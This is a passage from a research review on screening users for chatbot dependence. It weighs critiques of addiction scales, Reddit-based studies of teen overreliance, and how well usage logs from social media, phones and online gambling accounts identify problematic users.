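Still, some of the 74 people described harm. One felt almost helpless without a chatbot when facing a new problem, and another felt obliged to talk to one whenever they had a strong emotion such as anxiety. Several thought their skills were fading, a problem the addiction scales barely cover. The group may well have included a troubled minority that the medians hide. We can learn little about companion apps from this group, however, because only five of the 74 reported using chatbots for companionship.

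### The case against calling it addiction

*People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) argues against treating intensive or habitual chatbot use as an addiction. Its first argument is that new technologies have repeatedly caused moral panics, especially when people adopted them suddenly, and that ChatGPT fits this pattern. This history is a good reason for care, but it can't settle whether such use should be treated as an addiction, because some worries about new products turn out to be justified.

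The critics also question how dependence is measured. By early 2025 researchers had published at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. If a researcher rewrites the symptoms of drug addiction as statements about ChatGPT, some respondents will agree with them, and their share can then be mistaken for the prevalence of a disorder. Vasiliu, who shares this concern, cites studies that classed 17% of a group of Chinese adolescents as dependent on AI, rising to 24% a semester later, and 33% of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe as showing addictive patterns. Those figures depend on each team's own questions and scoring rules. This seems to be the strongest part of the critics' case, but it is an argument against the scales, and people could be dependent on chatbots even if every existing questionnaire were poor at identifying them.

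The critics argue that researchers should call a behaviour addictive only if they have convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment (trouble managing work, study, relationships or daily life). This standard is close to ICD-11's approach to gaming disorder and is hard to object to, except perhaps for requiring distress. Someone who is giving up other parts of their life for a chatbot may feel content while using it.

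The last premise, that existing research does not meet the standard, still looks broadly right for surveys. A year later, Vasiliu found mostly one-off questionnaires, which cannot show whether chatbot use caused a problem or resulted from it.

There is some clinical evidence, but very little. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all based on an idol he admired, and spent about two hours a day with them. His sleep and work suffered. With a psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the five with two sisterly characters and no love themes, and he improved over the next ten days. One patient does not establish a disorder, and his depression complicates the case, but the case did involve a clinician and problems in everyday life.

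The critics' argument is a reason to be cautious about the label. It is not evidence that nobody is dependent, and Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues do not need to claim that. They worry that doctors will treat people who are not ill and that governments will over-regulate a useful tool.

### What users describe on Reddit

The fullest accounts of harm come from users themselves. In the Drexel study, *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) matched 318 Reddit posts by teenagers to the six components of addiction. They also recorded lost sleep, falling grades and strained relationships. Some teenagers had cut down after recognising the harm or getting more involved in offline life, and others when the platform imposed new restrictions.

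Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* partly in reply to the critics. They analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit communities and again found reports of conflict and relapse. They sorted the accounts into three types: escapist roleplay, in which people immerse themselves in fictional worlds; pseudosocial companionship, in which the chatbot serves as a friend or partner; and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which people are drawn to information. Escapist roleplay was the most common, according to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*. A questionnaire about loneliness and companionship could therefore miss somebody who can't stop writing stories or asking questions.

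*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) is a much larger study. The researchers started with 895,600 posts from 260 communities and ended with 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. Their paraphrased examples cover everything on the critics' list. One user gave up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another kept choosing the chatbot over revising for upcoming exams, and a third had a panic attack after waking to find the site down. A fourth, whom school grades would not have identified, did well in several hard classes but took no pleasure in it and was still thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke.

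Posts like these are good evidence that some people experience their chatbot use as out of control and harmful, and they suggest what a questionnaire or an interviewer should ask about. But nobody examined the writers, so it is unknown whether a clinician would agree with them or whether the chatbot caused the trouble. The writers' ages are also uncertain. In a check of 1,000 posts, the classifier in the largest study found 74% of the posts labelled as written by teenagers, and about 5% of the posts it selected did not have that label.

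The posts in the other two studies, like the Drexel posts, cannot show how common dependence is. Shen's team ranked posts by how closely they matched the idea of addiction. In the largest study, 1,730 of the 3,930 posts contained material about the moral, social or academic harms of dependence, but the researchers had told the language model to look for such material. They decline to generalise their findings to all teenagers. People who haven't noticed their dependence, or don't mind it, are unlikely to post.

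Counting a screening method's false alarms requires a way to identify people who are not dependent as well as people who are. Collections of posts about addiction include few from people who are clearly not dependent, and the researchers had no usage logs to compare with the posts.

### Which yardstick a screening programme could defend

A company could judge its log signals against a scale score, users' own statements that they are dependent, evidence of functional impairment, or a clinical interview. The three invented users described at the start show how these standards would differ.

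| Yardstick | Likely result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scale score | Kit on a symptom scale, Desmond on an attachment scale | No cut-off tested against clinicians' judgement of chatbot users |
| Calling oneself dependent | Kit if Kit admits it, and possibly Desmond | People mean different things by "dependent" |
| Functional impairment | Kit | Depression or something else may be the cause |
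| Clinical interview | Kit | Slow, expensive and without agreed criteria |

The most defensible method today is a clinical interview that counts people as dependent only if they have lost control over their chatbot use and have an impairment that the chatbot plausibly causes or worsens. This standard meets most of the critics' demands without claiming that chatbot addiction is an established disorder. Vasiliu's provisional framework also looks for loss of control and impairment, along with continued use despite known harm and emotional reliance. A company should record emotional reliance but not require it, because Desmond relies on his Replika emotionally and is fine, while someone who can't stop asking ChatGPT questions may have no feelings for it.

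The interviewers should not see the person's questionnaire score or usage log, so that their judgement stays independent. Luo and colleagues withheld questionnaire scores from the psychiatrists who interviewed adolescents about social media. Interviewers should also ask whether the chatbot use or the person's problems came first, and what happened during any break from the chatbot. An interview still depends on what the person is willing to say, so with teenagers a parent's account or school attendance records would help, if the family agrees.

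Interviewing every user would be wasteful when dependence is rare. A company could use a questionnaire to choose whom to interview, as long as it also interviewed some low scorers. Suppose 10,000 users fill in a scale and 600 score high. Clinicians interview 300 of the high scorers and find 90 dependent, or 30%. They also interview 300 of the 9,400 low scorers and find three, or 1%. Applied to all 10,000 users, these rates give 180 dependent users among the high scorers and 94 among the low scorers, so the questionnaire alone would have missed about a third of all cases. The estimate is imprecise because the 94 is extrapolated from three people, but without interviewing low scorers the company would not know that the questionnaire had missed any cases.

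A company that can't pay for interviews could ask users a few direct questions instead. It might count a user as a probable case only if they report both a failure of control, such as trying to cut down and failing, and a specific harm, such as lost sleep, missed work or damaged relationships. Existing scales contain suitable statements. In Milton and colleagues' survey, the typical answer to these was the lowest possible, even among people who called themselves dependent, so requiring both would probably identify only a small group. The rule is untested, and the company should describe the users it identifies as reporting problems with their chatbot use, not as having a diagnosis.

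Someone who says they are dependent on a chatbot and wants help should be able to get it whatever their questionnaire score, and a company does not need a validated cut-off to offer it. But a screen trained to find everyone who would call themselves dependent would probably flag many people who simply use a chatbot several times a day.

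## What usage logs reveal about problematic social media and smartphone use

Several teams have compared questionnaire scores or clinicians' judgements with automatic records of people's phone and social media use. People with a problem tend to use these products more, but the relationship is weak, and no logged signal so far cleanly separates them from everyone else.

### How closely logged use follows questionnaire scores

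The broadest evidence comes from *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021), which pooled the results of earlier studies. It included 19 studies that had compared people's logged use with their scores on a problematic-use questionnaire, giving 40 results with a combined sample of 5,552. The pooled correlation was 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in logged use therefore account for only about 6% (0.25 squared) of the differences in scores.

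For a screening test that ranks people by logged use, this would mean an AUC of roughly 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. The estimate assumes that scores and logged use both follow bell curves and that the top-scoring 5% of people count as problematic users.

The result is fairly stable, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.29 and little variation between studies. More recently, Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, had 373 Americans aged 18 to 24 read their social media use off their phones' settings after two weeks. The correlations between these records and problematic-use scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.32, which is consistent with the earlier result.

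Random noise in people's answers explains very little of the weak correlation between questionnaire scores and logged use. If a questionnaire had a reliability of 0.85, as the Bergen scale did among Hungarian students, the standard correction for noise would raise the correlation only from 0.25 to 0.27. Faults in the logs may matter more. Parry and colleagues point out that tracking software can count background activity as use, leave gaps in the record, and change how people behave because they know they are being tracked.

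The main reason for the weak correlation of 0.25 is probably that problematic use and amount of use are different things. The questionnaires measure craving, loss of control and conflict, and a contented heavy user like Ruth has little of these to report. The correlation is therefore evidence against using total time as a measure of dependence, but some other pattern in the log might do better.

Questionnaire scores also correlate more strongly with distress than logged use does. Among the young adults in Calvert and colleagues' study, one problematic-use score correlated at 0.48 with symptoms of depression, while total logged social media time correlated at only 0.15 with insomnia. Part of this gap may arise because people in a low mood answer every questionnaire more negatively. But the gap still suggests that a company looking only at hours of use would miss much of the unhappiness that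 the questionnaires detect.

People are not very good at reporting how much they use media. Across 66 comparisons, Parry and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 between self-reported and logged use. In only 3 of 49 comparisons did a group's average estimate fall within 5% of its logged average, and overestimates were as common as underestimates. Because self-reported hours are a poor substitute for logs, the chatbot surveys that asked people how often they used ChatGPT warrant caution.

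### Facebook's own records

*Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (Cheng, Burke and Davis, 2019) is the largest single study, and it used Facebook's server logs. All three researchers worked for Facebook, which gave them access to records that outside researchers rarely see, but their employer also had an interest in a low estimate of problematic use. In May 2018 they advertised a survey to a random sample of American users, and 20,505 people took part. They then combined each person's answers with their activity over the previous four weeks.

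To count as a problematic user, a person had to report something from both of these groups:

- *Harm:* Facebook hurt their relationships "very much", hurt their work or school performance "greatly", had a "very negative" impact on their life, or cost them sleep "very often" or "always".
- *Lack of control or preoccupation:* they had very little or no control over their time on Facebook, or were very or extremely concerned about missing important posts.

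Unlike the Bergen total, this definition requires harm. Nadia, who has a fan account and good marks, would not count, while Owen, who is failing two subjects, probably would. One flaw is that somebody who worries about missing posts can qualify without having lost control.

After weighting the answers to correct for who responded, the team estimated that 3.1% of American Facebook users met the definition. They call this an upper bound because stricter definitions, such as one requiring several kinds of harm, would include fewer people. The estimate could still be too low, because the survey missed people who had left Facebook for good and some respondents may have played down their problems.

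Cheng and colleagues then compared problematic users with others of similar age, gender, number of friends and length of membership. The last column below is converted from their effect sizes.

| Logged over four weeks | Problematic users compared with others | Effect size (d) | Approximate AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time on the site | 21.6% more | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Number of different hours of the day with a visit | Higher | 0.24 | 0.57 |
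| Messages sent | 62.7% more | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Share of notifications answered | Higher | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Number of separate sessions | 13.5% more | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Share of sessions between midnight and 4 a.m. | Higher | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Notifications received | 27.4% more | 0.15 | 0.54 |

The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation describes how widely people vary). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen problematic user spends more time on the site than a randomly chosen other user. On average, the difference between two such people is 0.28 standard deviations. Because both people's times vary, these differences are more spread out than individual times, by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Dividing 0.28 by 1.41 gives 0.20, and a bell curve centred 0.20 of its own standard deviations above zero has 58% of its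 area above zero. The general formula is AUC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. The result is approximate because a few people use the site far more than others, so time on it doesn't follow a bell curve exactly.

The problematic user therefore spent more time on Facebook than the comparable user in about 58 of 100 such pairs. This is the strongest signal in the table. With 20,505 respondents, even a difference this small is statistically significant, so statistical significance is little evidence that a signal would be useful for screening.

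A company might identify problematic users somewhat better by also considering age and gender, which the team controlled for by matching. People under 25 were almost twice as likely as others to be problematic users. Men were 1.4 times as likely as women to report problematic use, but women in the sample spent 16% more time on the site, so ranking users by time alone would tend to place women higher.

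Problematic users spent a smaller share of their time in the News Feed than other users (by 7.7%) and a larger share looking at profiles (by 17.9%). They also sent 38.7% more messages per hour. This pattern doesn't fit the image of someone scrolling through endless posts. A crisis in their lives could explain it. People who had been through a breakup in the past two months were 2.4 times as likely to report problematic use, and someone who has just broken up may well message friends, look at an ex's profile and sleep badly. Life events were associated with more messages in both groups, but problematic users still sent more after the team controlled for those events.

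The night-time result partly reflects how the study defined problematic use. Frequently losing sleep because of Facebook counted as a harm, so the study classified some people who stayed up late on Facebook as problematic users for that reason, as long as they also reported preoccupation or a lack of control.

Problematic users were also 2.6 times as likely to have deactivated their accounts during the four weeks and then come back. Deactivation is too rare to identify most problematic users, even though the relative difference is much larger than the 21.6% difference in time spent. If 1% of other users deactivated in a month, 2.6% of problematic users would, so a screen that relied on deactivation would miss more than 97% of them. Its AUC would be about 0.51 (the formula above does not work for a yes-or-no signal).

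### Phone records and psychiatrists' interviews

Few log studies have checked their measures against clinicians' judgements. *Incorporation of Mobile Application (App) Measures Into the Diagnosis of Smartphone Addiction* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2017) studied 79 students, mostly men, from engineering and computing departments at two universities in Taiwan. For three to four weeks, an app recorded each time a student's phone screen turned on or off. One of three psychiatrists then interviewed each student, and the other two watched a video of the interview.

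The psychiatrists diagnosed each student twice, once from the interview alone and once from the interview and the app's data. Each method classed 28 of the 79 students as addicted, but ten students' diagnoses differed between the two. The table gives the AUC of each logged signal against each diagnosis.

| Logged signal | Interview alone | Interview plus app data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of uses per day | 0.63 | 0.70 |
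| Duration of daily use | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Rise in the number of uses over the month | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Rise in the typical length of a use | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| First three combined | 0.71 | 0.79 |

The figure of 0.79 is circular. When the psychiatrists made the second diagnosis, they knew how far each student had underestimated their phone time, whether the student used the phone more than 68.4 times a day, and whether their typical use was getting longer. Suppose a psychiatrist is undecided after interviewing a student, then diagnoses addiction because the app counted 110 uses a day. If the researchers then test whether frequent use predicts addiction, this student counts as a correct prediction, although frequent use helped to produce the diagnosis.

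Students with smartphone addiction tend to underestimate their use, so it was sensible for Lin and colleagues to show psychiatrists the data. The second diagnosis may even be more accurate, but it can't serve as an independent test of the same data, so 0.71 is the fairer estimate.

Even 0.71 is probably an overestimate, because the team picked the three signals that had done well among these 79 students, then fitted and tested the combined score on the same students. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.59 to 0.83, or from little better than guessing to fairly good.

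The study also tested tolerance, measured by whether the typical length of a logged use rose over the month. This measure agreed with the second diagnosis for 50.6% of students, even though the psychiatrists had seen the same signal. Labeling every student as not addicted would have agreed for 65%. The measure flagged 10 of the 28 addicted students and 21 of the 51 others.

Lin and colleagues suggest that tolerance may not be central to smartphone addiction, or that a month is too short to detect it. Measuring how long each use lasts may also be a mistake, since they consider frequent short checks typical of the addiction. The rise in the number of uses better matched the diagnosis based on the interview alone (0.63), but matched the other diagnosis less well. A company would need several months of data to treat rising use as a warning sign.

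A South Korean team, Choi, Rho and colleagues (2017), reported a higher figure in *Smartphone dependence classification using tensor factorization*, with an AUC of 0.82 for identifying which adults belonged to an addiction group. Of the 48 adults studied, 25 had been placed in that group based on a questionnaire and an interview with a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist. The team recorded which kinds of app each person used in every ten-minute slot of the day, then reduced the records to six patterns, such as gaming at night, and used these for the classification.

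That figure, however, measures how well the model judged whether each of 760 days of phone use came from an addicted person. The reported method did not keep all of one person's days together, so some could have been used to build the model and others to test it. If one addicted participant read online cartoons every night at 2 a.m., the model could learn that habit and then recognise the same person on another night. A company would learn little from this about how well the model would judge someone new.

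### TikTok records that users donated

Outside researchers usually can't access a company's servers, so some use data donation, in which people request their own records from the company and pass them to the researchers. Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, began with 1,590 TikTok users in the United States and Europe and adapted the Bergen questions to TikTok. They placed participants in the highest of three groups for scoring at least 3 on four or more of the six questions or for agreeing that they were addicted.

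This loose rule put 436 people, 27% of the sample, in the highest group. Of these, 78 were included only because they called themselves addicted, and Anderson and Wood found that this self-description was a poor guide to addiction among Instagram users. The team then obtained usable records from 107 people, 39 of them in the highest group.

People in the highest group watched TikTok for an average of 1 hour 27 minutes a day, compared with 1 hour 2 minutes in the middle group and 50 minutes in the lowest. The difference between the highest and lowest groups had an effect size of 0.83, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.72. The highest group also did 56% of its watching between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m., compared with 49% in the lowest group.

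The average session lasted eight or nine minutes in every group, so the difference was in how often people came back. The highest and middle groups returned every four to five hours on average, and the lowest group every nine hours. How often people returned therefore distinguished those with few symptoms from everyone else, but not moderate cases from severe ones. Yang and colleagues found no significant differences in how often people watched videos to the end, how often they liked or shared them, or how positive the videos' descriptions were.

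The team next trained models to identify the highest group using viewing time, number of videos per session, gaps between sessions and amount of positive content. The best model had a precision of 0.67 and a sensitivity of 0.46, for an F1 of 0.55. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | People flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed cases | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
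| Viewing time only | 28 | 16 | 12 | 23 | 0.48 |
| All four signals | 27 | 18 | 9 | 21 | 0.55 |
| Flagging everybody | 107 | 39 | 68 | 0 | 0.53 |

An F1 of 0.55 means little here. Flagging all 107 people would score almost as well (last row), because more than a third of them belonged to the highest group. The model is more useful than that comparison suggests, since it correctly did not flag 59 of the other 68 people, which F1 does not count. Still, it missed more than half of the people in the highest group.

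Adding three signals to viewing time found two more cases and removed three false alarms. Even this gain may be partly luck, because Yang and colleagues chose most of the signals after seeing that they differed between groups in the same 107 people, and reported the best of five types of model. They conclude that addiction is difficult to predict from basic usage data. They suspect that the data lack social information, since hours spent making dance videos with friends may be less worrying than hours spent scrolling to avoid people.

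### Which signals are strongest

The table ranks the signals by how well they separate the two groups. It uses Cheng and colleagues' results, Lin and colleagues' results against the interview alone, and a comparison of Yang and colleagues' highest and lowest groups. That comparison leaves out the people in the middle, who are the hardest to classify, so the upper ends of the ranges are probably too high.

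| Signal | AUC | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 0.58–0.72 | Also picks out contented heavy users |
| Frequency of use | 0.55–0.69 | Rises with mild symptoms as well as severe ones |
| Night use | 0.55–0.62 | Overlaps with questions about lost sleep |
| Attempts to quit | About 0.51 | Too rare to find most cases |

The top two signals, time spent and frequency of use, rank closely. Time was slightly ahead on Facebook and TikTok, and frequency was slightly ahead among the Taiwanese students, so a company would have little reason to record one and ignore the other. They also overlap, since people who open an app more often usually spend more total time on it. This helps explain why combining signals improved the results only modestly.

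Total time may also be a better indicator of problematic use for some people than for others. Wazulin, Jamin and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of smartphone use characteristics underlying problematic smartphone use by dense longitudinal smartphone tracking*, followed 186 people for 60 days. The 86 classed as problematic users by the short Smartphone Addiction Scale used their phones for 4.2 hours a day, and the other 100 for 3.3 hours. When the team analysed men and women separately, total use differed significantly only among men. Among women, the only significant difference was in the use of communication apps. Problematic users of both genders reported more depression and a lower quality of life, so a single limit on daily hours might miss many women who are struggling.

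Night use is a weaker sign of problematic use than is often assumed. In Choi and colleagues' data, people used entertainment apps mainly between midnight and 5 a.m., and the addiction group spent much longer on them than the control group (a median of 36 minutes against 10.5 on days when the pattern appeared). But for social networking, the gap between the groups was larger by day (29 minutes against 9) than at night (24 against 13). Part of the night-time difference may reflect more use at every hour.

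Attempts to quit come last because so few people make one in any given month, but an attempt is informative about the person who makes it. On Facebook, problematic users were 2.6 times as likely as other users to deactivate their accounts. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, they would be only about 1.9 times as likely to spend more time on the site than 98% of other users do. Kit's two reinstallations are therefore better evidence of a problem than being among the heaviest users would be. A company could use such events to increase its suspicion of particular users, as long as it did not treat their absence as reassuring.

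### Volunteers and small samples

Only 107 of the 1,590 people in the TikTok survey, or 7%, ended up in the analysis. Of the 430 who signed up to donate, 187 returned to the donation site. The team then excluded 48 who had been active on fewer than 90 of the past 180 days and 32 whose files were in the wrong format. Low participation is common in this kind of research. Scott Griffiths, Halliwell and colleagues (2026) cite compliance rates of 13% to 35% when researchers ask people for their phone records, in *Self‐Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use*.

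People who drop out or are excluded may differ from those who stay in ways that make a signal look stronger or weaker than it is. Someone ashamed of watching TikTok until four in the morning may not want researchers to see it, which would remove some of the clearest cases. In the Korean study, four people uninstalled the monitoring app or forced it to stop, and nobody knows what their logs would have shown. The 90-day rule was meant to ensure good data, but it could also exclude a person who had quit for three months and relapsed.

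Relying on volunteers can also leave the groups unbalanced. Among the TikTok donors, 62% of the highest group were women and 60% of the lowest group were men, so some of the difference in viewing time may be due to gender. The highest group had 39 people, which made it hard to separate gender differences from differences between the groups. With a group that size, classifying one person differently would change the model's sensitivity by almost three percentage points.

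A company already has its users' logs, so it doesn't need people to donate them. It still needs volunteers to answer questions about problems such as lost sleep, because it can't make users answer, and it needs those answers to interpret the logs. The Facebook respondents were on average 3.6 years older than active users in general, had 20% more friends, and were more often women. Cheng and colleagues add that people who stay up late may be more willing to fill in surveys. But a company can compare the logs of people who answer with those of people who don't, and give more weight to underrepresented kinds of user. Outside researchers usually can't, because they don't see the logs of people who refuse.

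### Survey answers described as usage data

Some research that appears to predict addiction from usage logs doesn't use any logs. Lee and Kim (2021), in *Prediction of Problematic Smartphone Use*, aimed to explore prediction "with mobile phone log data" and reported an accuracy of 82.59%. But their data came from a South Korean survey of 29,712 people. The model's 27 inputs were answers to multiple-choice questions about things a phone could in principle record, such as how often the person used it and how much they spent on games.

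Lee and Kim say in the article that they used survey data, not actual usage, but readers who see only the abstract or a citation may miss this. *Protocol for AI-based prediction of problematic digital technology use among Indian youth* (2026) lists their 82.59% accuracy in a table of prediction studies, next to 87.6% for another model built on a South Korean survey. The accuracy figure is also misleading because the most accurate of the three types of model Lee and Kim tried found the smallest share of the problematic users.

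Survey answers can't replace logs, even when they are broadly truthful. Griffiths and colleagues asked 103 people how often they had used TikTok in the past month and then obtained their records. The answers correlated fairly well (0.55) with the number of videos TikTok had shown them. But two people who both answered "sometimes" had been shown 99 and 19,526 videos.

A model that predicts one set of questionnaire answers from another also has an unfair advantage over a model that uses logs. A person who feels bad about their phone use may exaggerate both their hours and their symptoms, which makes the two agree. The advantage is greater when the inputs include earlier scores on the same questionnaire. In *Mental health, personality, and cross-addictions as predictors of social media addiction* (2026), the strongest predictors of later problematic use included people's earlier Bergen scores.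 Using those scores is reasonable for studying who stays at risk, but a company with only logs would not have them.

The real logs described here gave AUCs between about 0.5 and 0.8, and the figures near 0.8 came from a circular diagnosis and from a test where the same people could appear in both the training and test data. An AUC above 0.9 for "usage data" is therefore a reason to check first whether a device recorded the use or participants reported it.

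## What gambling companies' monitoring of player accounts shows

Online gambling companies already search their account records for customers who are losing control of their gambling. Their task is easier than a chatbot company's would be, because gambling disorder is an established diagnosis and the records include how much money each player loses. Even so, when French and Australian researchers checked flags based on account records against a questionnaire for problem gambling, at least half of the flags were wrong.

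### What an operator records

A gambling operator logs every deposit, bet, win and withdrawal, with the time. In an invented example, a player named Marek deposits €50 at 10 p.m. and loses it by 10.20. He deposits another €50 at 10.30, loses that by 11.10, and deposits €100 at 11.40. After midnight he wins €200 and asks to withdraw it, then cancels the withdrawal and loses the money. At 1.30 a.m. his bank refuses another deposit.

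The night play, the cancelled withdrawal and the failed payment all appear directly in the log. Chasing, or continuing to gamble to win back losses, is harder to identify because it depends on the player's intentions. Perrot, Hardouin and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a prediction model for online gambling problems*, counted two stand-ins for it: three deposits within 12 hours, and a deposit less than an hour after a bet. Marek's evening contains one of the first and two of the second, but so might the evening of someone who deposits small sums to keep spending down.

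The simplest screening systems add up points. *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) describes nine "markers of harm" that five large operators agreed on, including late-night gambling, failed deposits and more frequent deposits. Each marker scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more out of 27 leads to an intervention.

When other researchers applied the markers to records from the betting site bwin, very few players reached that score. Auer and Griffiths report that under 1% of players did so on an average day. Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka (2025), in *Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm*, say that under 1% ever did, and suspect that the thresholds are too high. These figures are not equivalent, because a system that flags few people on any one day could still flag many over a year. High scores went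 largely to the players who bet the most, so the markers may mainly identify heavy use.

### How researchers train a risk model

Newer systems use examples to learn which signals matter. The examples usually come from players' answers to the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), a nine-question survey on topics such as borrowing money to gamble, stress, and financial trouble. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more counts as problem gambling.

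Perrot and colleagues' French study followed the usual procedure. The national regulator emailed 840,797 people with active accounts for poker, horse racing or sports betting, and 1.1% of them completed a survey that included the PGSI. The regulator then linked the respondents' answers to their records from every licensed operator. The team summarized four months of activity in 22 measures, such as the number of deposits, the number of days gambled, and how much a player's gambling had changed from their own recent habits.

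They used 80% of the players to train a random forest, a method that builds many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers, and the trees' combined results give the player's score. The team set the threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, then tested the model on the other 20%. They did the same for lottery players, 1.9% of whom had answered.

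| Test group | Poker, racing and sports | Lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 1,472 | 1,016 |
| Problem gamblers | 110 (7.5%) | 11 (1.1%) |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Sensitivity | 76% | 55% |
| Specificity | 78% | 91% |
| Players flagged | 383 | 96 |
| Positive predictive value | 22% | 6% |

The last row is calculated from the team's counts. About one in five flagged players in the first group was a problem gambler, compared with one in sixteen in the second, mainly because problem gambling was seven times rarer among lottery players. The lottery model's AUC is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.93, because it is based on only 11 problem gamblers.

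Of the 300 poker players and bettors whom the model wrongly flagged, 208 still reported at least one symptom on the PGSI. Sending them a message about spending limits would do little harm, but closing their accounts would be hard to justify.

The model missed 27 problem gamblers in that group. The team found a possible explanation for 12 of them in the survey, such as gambling mostly offline or blaming a game that the records did not cover. They then reported "corrected" results, in which the model found 85% of problem gamblers. But they had removed only players the model had misclassified, so this figure could only go up. An operator couldn't make the same correction, because it doesn't have the survey answers.

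### Results from Canada, Australia and an online casino

One of the few tests of whether a model keeps working over time used data from the Quebec government's gambling site. Murch and Kairouz (2023), in *Development and 30-Month Revalidation of a Machine Learning System*, trained a model on 9,145 of the site's users. It correctly flagged 81.9% of those with a PGSI score of 8 or more, and correctly left 72.2% of the others unflagged. If 10% of users were problem gamblers by this measure, about one in four flagged users would be a problem gambler.

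The researchers surveyed another 11,258 users 30 months later and obtained almost the same figures, 81.9% and 73.9%. Murch, Kairouz and French (2023) report in *30-Month revalidation to determine the temporal stability of machine learning models* that sensitivity and specificity had changed significantly and that they had to reset the thresholds to restore both, so the matching figures probably come from the new thresholds. A chatbot company that changes its product every few months would need to check its model much more often.

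*Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors* (Heirene, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,470 customers of two Australian betting sites. Its models used only account data and had an AUC of 0.74 to 0.75, and 30 days of records worked about as well as six months. According to a research summary from the University of Sydney, the models identified 65% to 76% of high-risk customers, and 33% to 50% of the customers they flagged were high-risk.

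Asking customers how satisfied they were with their gambling raised the AUC to 0.84, and also asking how many gambling accounts they held raised it to 0.85. Part of that gain may be artificial, as with other models that predict some survey answers from others. But a chatbot company could easily test whether a similar question improves predictions from its own logs as much.

Auer and Griffiths studied 945 customers of a European online casino who had filled in the PGSI on its "Responsible Gaming" page. They first removed 342 people who had answered implausibly fast, some of whom had given the top answer to every question. Their better model had an AUC of 0.73. The comparison of average behaviour over the previous 30 days is more surprising:

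| | Problem gamblers (248) | Others (697) |
|---|---|---|
| Total deposited | €432 | €631 |
| Total bet | €3,253 | €7,032 |
| Days gambled | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| Deposits per session | 1.41 | 1.04 |
| Loss per session | €42.73 | €0.06 |
| Took a break from play | 46% | 12% |

Problem gamblers deposited and bet less in total than the others. Auer and Griffiths attribute this to many of them having blocked their own accounts for part of the month, which left fewer days to gamble, but say they lost more on the days they gambled. An operator that ranked these players by monthly spending would tend to put the problem gamblers lower. People who seek out a page about responsible gambling may be unusually likely to take breaks, so the pattern could be weaker among other customers. It is still a good reason to measure chatbot use per active day as well as per month, because a user who keeps quitting and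 coming back could also have a low monthly total.

None of these studies checked the models against a clinician's judgement. *Online Gambling Detection Systems*, a systematic review, notes that research on detecting gambling harm relies on proxies rather than clinical diagnoses. The figures therefore measure agreement with a questionnaire, even though gambling disorder is a recognised condition.

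Murch, French and Kairouz (2025), in *Online Gamblers' Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, asked 107 Canadian gamblers how accurate such a system should be. The participants rated 36 hypothetical tools, and those they considered ready for use had an average sensitivity of about 74% and specificity of about 69%. Most published models fell short of that standard. The French model for poker and betting meets it, yet nearly four in five of its flags were wrong. The participants saw error rates for people with and without gambling problems but weren't told how rare problem gambling is, so they could not have known that most flags from a tool they approved might be wrong.

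### Why self-exclusion is a poor stand-in for harm

Some researchers train their models to predict self-exclusion, which means asking an operator to block one's own account. Self-exclusion data is much easier to collect than PGSI scores, because operators record self-exclusions for every customer, not just the 1% or 2% who answer a survey. Each record also has a date, so researchers can check whether the warning signs came first.

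Self-exclusion does not seem easier to predict than scores on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI). Finkenwirth and MacDonald (2020) used records from Canadian online gamblers and reported performance between 0.65 and 0.76, similar to the AUCs of models that predict PGSI scores. The most informative signal was how much a player's betting varied from session to session.

Self-exclusion matched problem gambling poorly in the French test group. Of the 110 poker players and bettors with a PGSI score of 8 or more, 42 had ever excluded themselves, as had 104 of the other 1,362. (Perrot and colleagues describe these as the groups the model predicted, but the totals match the groups based on PGSI answers.) As a test for current problem gambling, self-exclusion would have a sensitivity of 38% and a positive predictive value of 29%. Some of the 104 may have recovered from a past problem, perhaps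 because they excluded themselves. But the 68 problem gamblers who had never excluded themselves would count as healthy in training data labelled by self-exclusion, and a model trained on those data would tend to miss people like them.

People also exclude themselves for other reasons. Auer and Griffiths cite a study of players who closed their accounts for six months. Just over half of them did so within a week of opening the account, which left hardly any history for a model to learn from.

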